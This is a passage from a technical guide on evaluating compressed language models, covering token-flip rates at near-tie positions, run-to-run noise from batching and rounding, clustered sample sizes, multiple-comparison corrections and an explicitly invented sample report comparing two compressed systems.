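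Weighting every token equally suits questions about computation, such as how many positions a system would have to recompute, while weighting every response equally is closer to what a typical user sees. If the two results disagree, the report should include both, preferably with separate rates for short and long responses. A response with no fragile positions has no flip rate for such positions, so the report should also include the number of responses the evaluator left out for this reason.

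Length matters in free generation too, because a shorter response has fewer chances to diverge. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to widen small gaps, the share of responses that batching changed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. They checked that the average length had stayed about the same (119 and 121 tokens), so shorter responses don't explain the drop.

### Run the reference model against itself

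Before attributing a flip to compression, the evaluator should run the unchanged model twice under identical conditions, as Du et al. and Nagisettygari & Sindiramutty did. If any token flips between those two runs, comparing the original model with the compressed one can't separate the effect of compression from randomness in the setup.

The next control is to run the unchanged model with the batch sizes and text lengths that users will encounter. Several settings are needed because the effect of batching can disappear at some text lengths, as it did in the earlier test of a small Qwen model. The fuller results below give the share of top-two gaps that batching changed and show that batch size matters too.

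| Length in tokens | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 320 | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 384 tokens, batches of 32 changed nothing, but batches of 16 changed more than half of the gaps. Testing more settings doesn't always provide more information, though. In another test, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order each time.

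Rounding needs a separate check. In Felicio's bfloat16 runs, between 0.15% and 6.21% of positions had exact ties for first place, depending on the model and text. Rounding distorted Felicio's estimates from these runs of how common very small gaps were, so much that the estimates were negative for 50 of 54 combinations of model and text. Computing the final logits in 32-bit, as recommended earlier, avoids this.

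Users who run the model in bfloat16 will still encounter the ties. A reasonable compromise is to count flips in the format users will use, sort positions by 32-bit gaps, and report the number of exact ties separately.

The evaluator should also read some of the reference text. Felicio found that when Gemma models continued raw text greedily, at least 99% of the outputs were highly repetitive. Repetition makes most positions artificially easy to predict, and the usual relation between KL divergence and flips no longer held. Felicio discarded those texts and now rejects any set in which more than 10% of the responses are highly repetitive.

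### How many positions are enough?

Suppose 2% of positions are fragile. A test of 100,000 tokens then has 2,000 fragile positions. If 5% of them flip and the flips are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) = 0.0096,

or about one percentage point either way.

Positions in the same response share a topic, a style and sometimes an earlier mistake, so their flips are rarely independent. If each response has *m* fragile positions and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect,

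1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 100 responses, 20 fragile positions in each and a correlation of 0.1 between positions in the same response, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 2,000 positions therefore give about as much information as 690 independent ones, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √2.9, to about 1.6 points.

Longer responses are therefore a poor way to increase precision. The table shows two ways to collect ten times as many tokens, assuming the correlation stays at 0.1.

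| Test | Fragile positions | Worth this many independent ones | Margin at a 5% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 responses of 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 690 | 1.6 points |
| 100 responses of 10,000 tokens | 20,000 | 957 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens | 20,000 | 6,897 | 0.5 points |

Related test questions have the same effect on benchmark scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate error bars for language model evaluations. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether an evaluator can predict the effect of related questions in advance. Qiu drew 100 arithmetic problems either from 100 different templates or from ten templates with ten variants each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals calculated as if the problems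 were independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

A pilot on 15 other questions predicted the increase almost exactly when the calculation followed the actual sampling plan. An evaluator can estimate ρ for flips from a pilot in the same way.

The usual alternative is a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole responses at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. It needs many responses. In Qiu's ten-template test, its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When all the tasks in a programming benchmark came from one source, the intervals never contained it, because redrawing that source always gives the same tasks.

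Rates near zero need a different interval, because the formula above gives a margin of zero when there are no flips. Anglin recommends the Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval, both of which work much better in small samples. When there are no flips, a simple calculation also gives an upper limit. The batching experiment had no flips at 1,158 positions with gaps between 0.05 and 0.1. If the true flip rate were 0.26%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9974^1158, or about 5%, so rates up to 0.26% are plausible. With a design effect of 2.9, the limit would be about 0.75%.

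More tokens can't make up for too few models or tasks. Felicio tested 802 altered copies but treated the 54 combinations of model and text as the independent units, because copies of one model on one text share the same gaps. Khan and colleagues had 36,724 positions but only 150 problems. In free generation, the model solved 64.0% of the problems with 8 bits and 62.7% when it used 8 bits only at high-entropy steps. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 5.3. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 1,700 problems.

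### Looking for a bad group

Positions can be grouped by token type or by place in the response, as well as by gap size. MiniMax's models failed on particular tokens, and grouping by token type could have revealed this. Khan and colleagues also grouped positions by tenths of the response. Their responses averaged about 245 tokens, so each tenth covers roughly 24, but half of the 4-bit model's responses had already diverged from the 8-bit ones by about the second token. A separate group for the first few tokens would show this early divergence better.

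The kind of prompt tested can matter just as much. Shewale and colleagues found that compression changed 12% to 13% of a reward model's preferences on deliberately tricky instructions, but only a few percent on easy chat.

Anyone who checks many groups is likely to find one that looks bad by chance. If there are 20 independent groups with no real differences, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

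The worst group will also look worse than it is. Suppose an evaluator divides the fragile positions into 50 groups of 40, and every group has a true flip rate of 5%. The groups will average two flips, but the worst will typically have five or six, a rate of 12.5% or 15%. If the evaluator tests that group again on new text, its expected rate is 5%.

One safeguard is to name the main comparisons beforehand. *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of misleading information in prompts, widens the intervals for its two main comparisons to allow for testing both, and labels all its other intervals exploratory. Another is to correct for every test, including those that don't appear in the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this for every pair of models and every subset of a benchmark. When Shewale and colleagues corrected for their 66 tests, eight of the 41 results that had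 looked significant no longer did.

New data is the best check. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a ratio that seemed to show which models would benefit from their training method. It correctly predicted the results for six models, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times. They then tried two more models with identical ratios, and the method worked as predicted on one but not the other.

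### A sample report

This example is invented. Systems X and Y are two compressed copies of the same model. The evaluator scored both on 100 greedy responses by the original model, each 1,000 tokens long. Before the test, the evaluator defined a fragile position as one with a gap below 0.25, a confident position as one whose top token had a probability of at least 0.95, and an ambiguous position as any other. The brackets contain 95% intervals, which for the flip rates are Wilson intervals with a design effect of 2.9.

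| Line | System X | System Y | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | 99.8% | 99.8% | Whether to reject a badly damaged copy |
| Mean total variation | 0.002 | 0.002 | Whether the copy would work well as a draft model |
| Original model against itself, at users' batch sizes | 15 flips, all fragile | 15 flips, all fragile | Whether the copy's flips exceed ordinary noise |
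| Flip rate at fragile positions (2% of all) | 9.5% (7.5 to 11.9) | 3.0% (2.0 to 4.6) | Whether to recompute near-ties more precisely |
| Flip rate at ambiguous positions (8%) | 0.13% (0.05 to 0.34) | 0.25% (0.12 to 0.52) | Whether recomputing only the fragile positions would be enough |
| Flip rate at confident positions (90%) | 0% (0 to 0.01) | 0.13% (0.10 to 0.18) | Whether to look for a fault before release |
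| 99.9th percentile of total variation | 0.12 | 0.58 | Whether to inspect the worst positions by hand |
| Responses without a flip | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 | Whether users can expect identical text |
| Median tokens before the first split | 430 | 660 | How long a response can be before it usually differs |
| Tasks lost and gained, out of 1,000 | 24 lost, 22 gained | 75 lost, 25 gained | Whether to release the copy |
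| Net change in tasks solved, in points | −0.2 (−1.5 to +1.1) | −5.0 (−6.9 to −3.1) | Whether the loss is acceptable |

Both systems have 200 flips, so their agreement is identical. In system X, 190 of the flips are at fragile positions, 10 are at ambiguous ones and none are at confident ones. In system Y, 60 are at fragile positions, 20 are at ambiguous ones and 120 are at confident ones. The 120 flips at confident positions suggest a fault, and the evaluator should check whether they share a token type or a subject. A full report would repeat the three flip rates with at least one narrower and one wider cutoff.

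System Y looks better on the two lines about identical text because its flips are concentrated in fewer responses. Someone who needs exact copies of the original text might prefer it, but it also loses more tasks.

The task results come from free generation on a separate set of 1,000 tasks. The report lists losses and gains separately because they can cancel out. In one of Shewale and colleagues' tests, compression changed 4% of a reward model's preferences, but accuracy fell by only 0.03 points because 60 preferences became wrong and 59 became right.

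On these results, system Y isn't ready for release. System X may be, but its interval includes a loss of 1.5 points. If a loss of one point would be unacceptable, the evaluator needs more tasks, and about 7,000 would narrow the margin to half a point. To look for the cause of system Y's losses, the evaluator can start with the 75 lost tasks, find the first flip at a confident position in each one, and let the original model continue from each of the two tokens.
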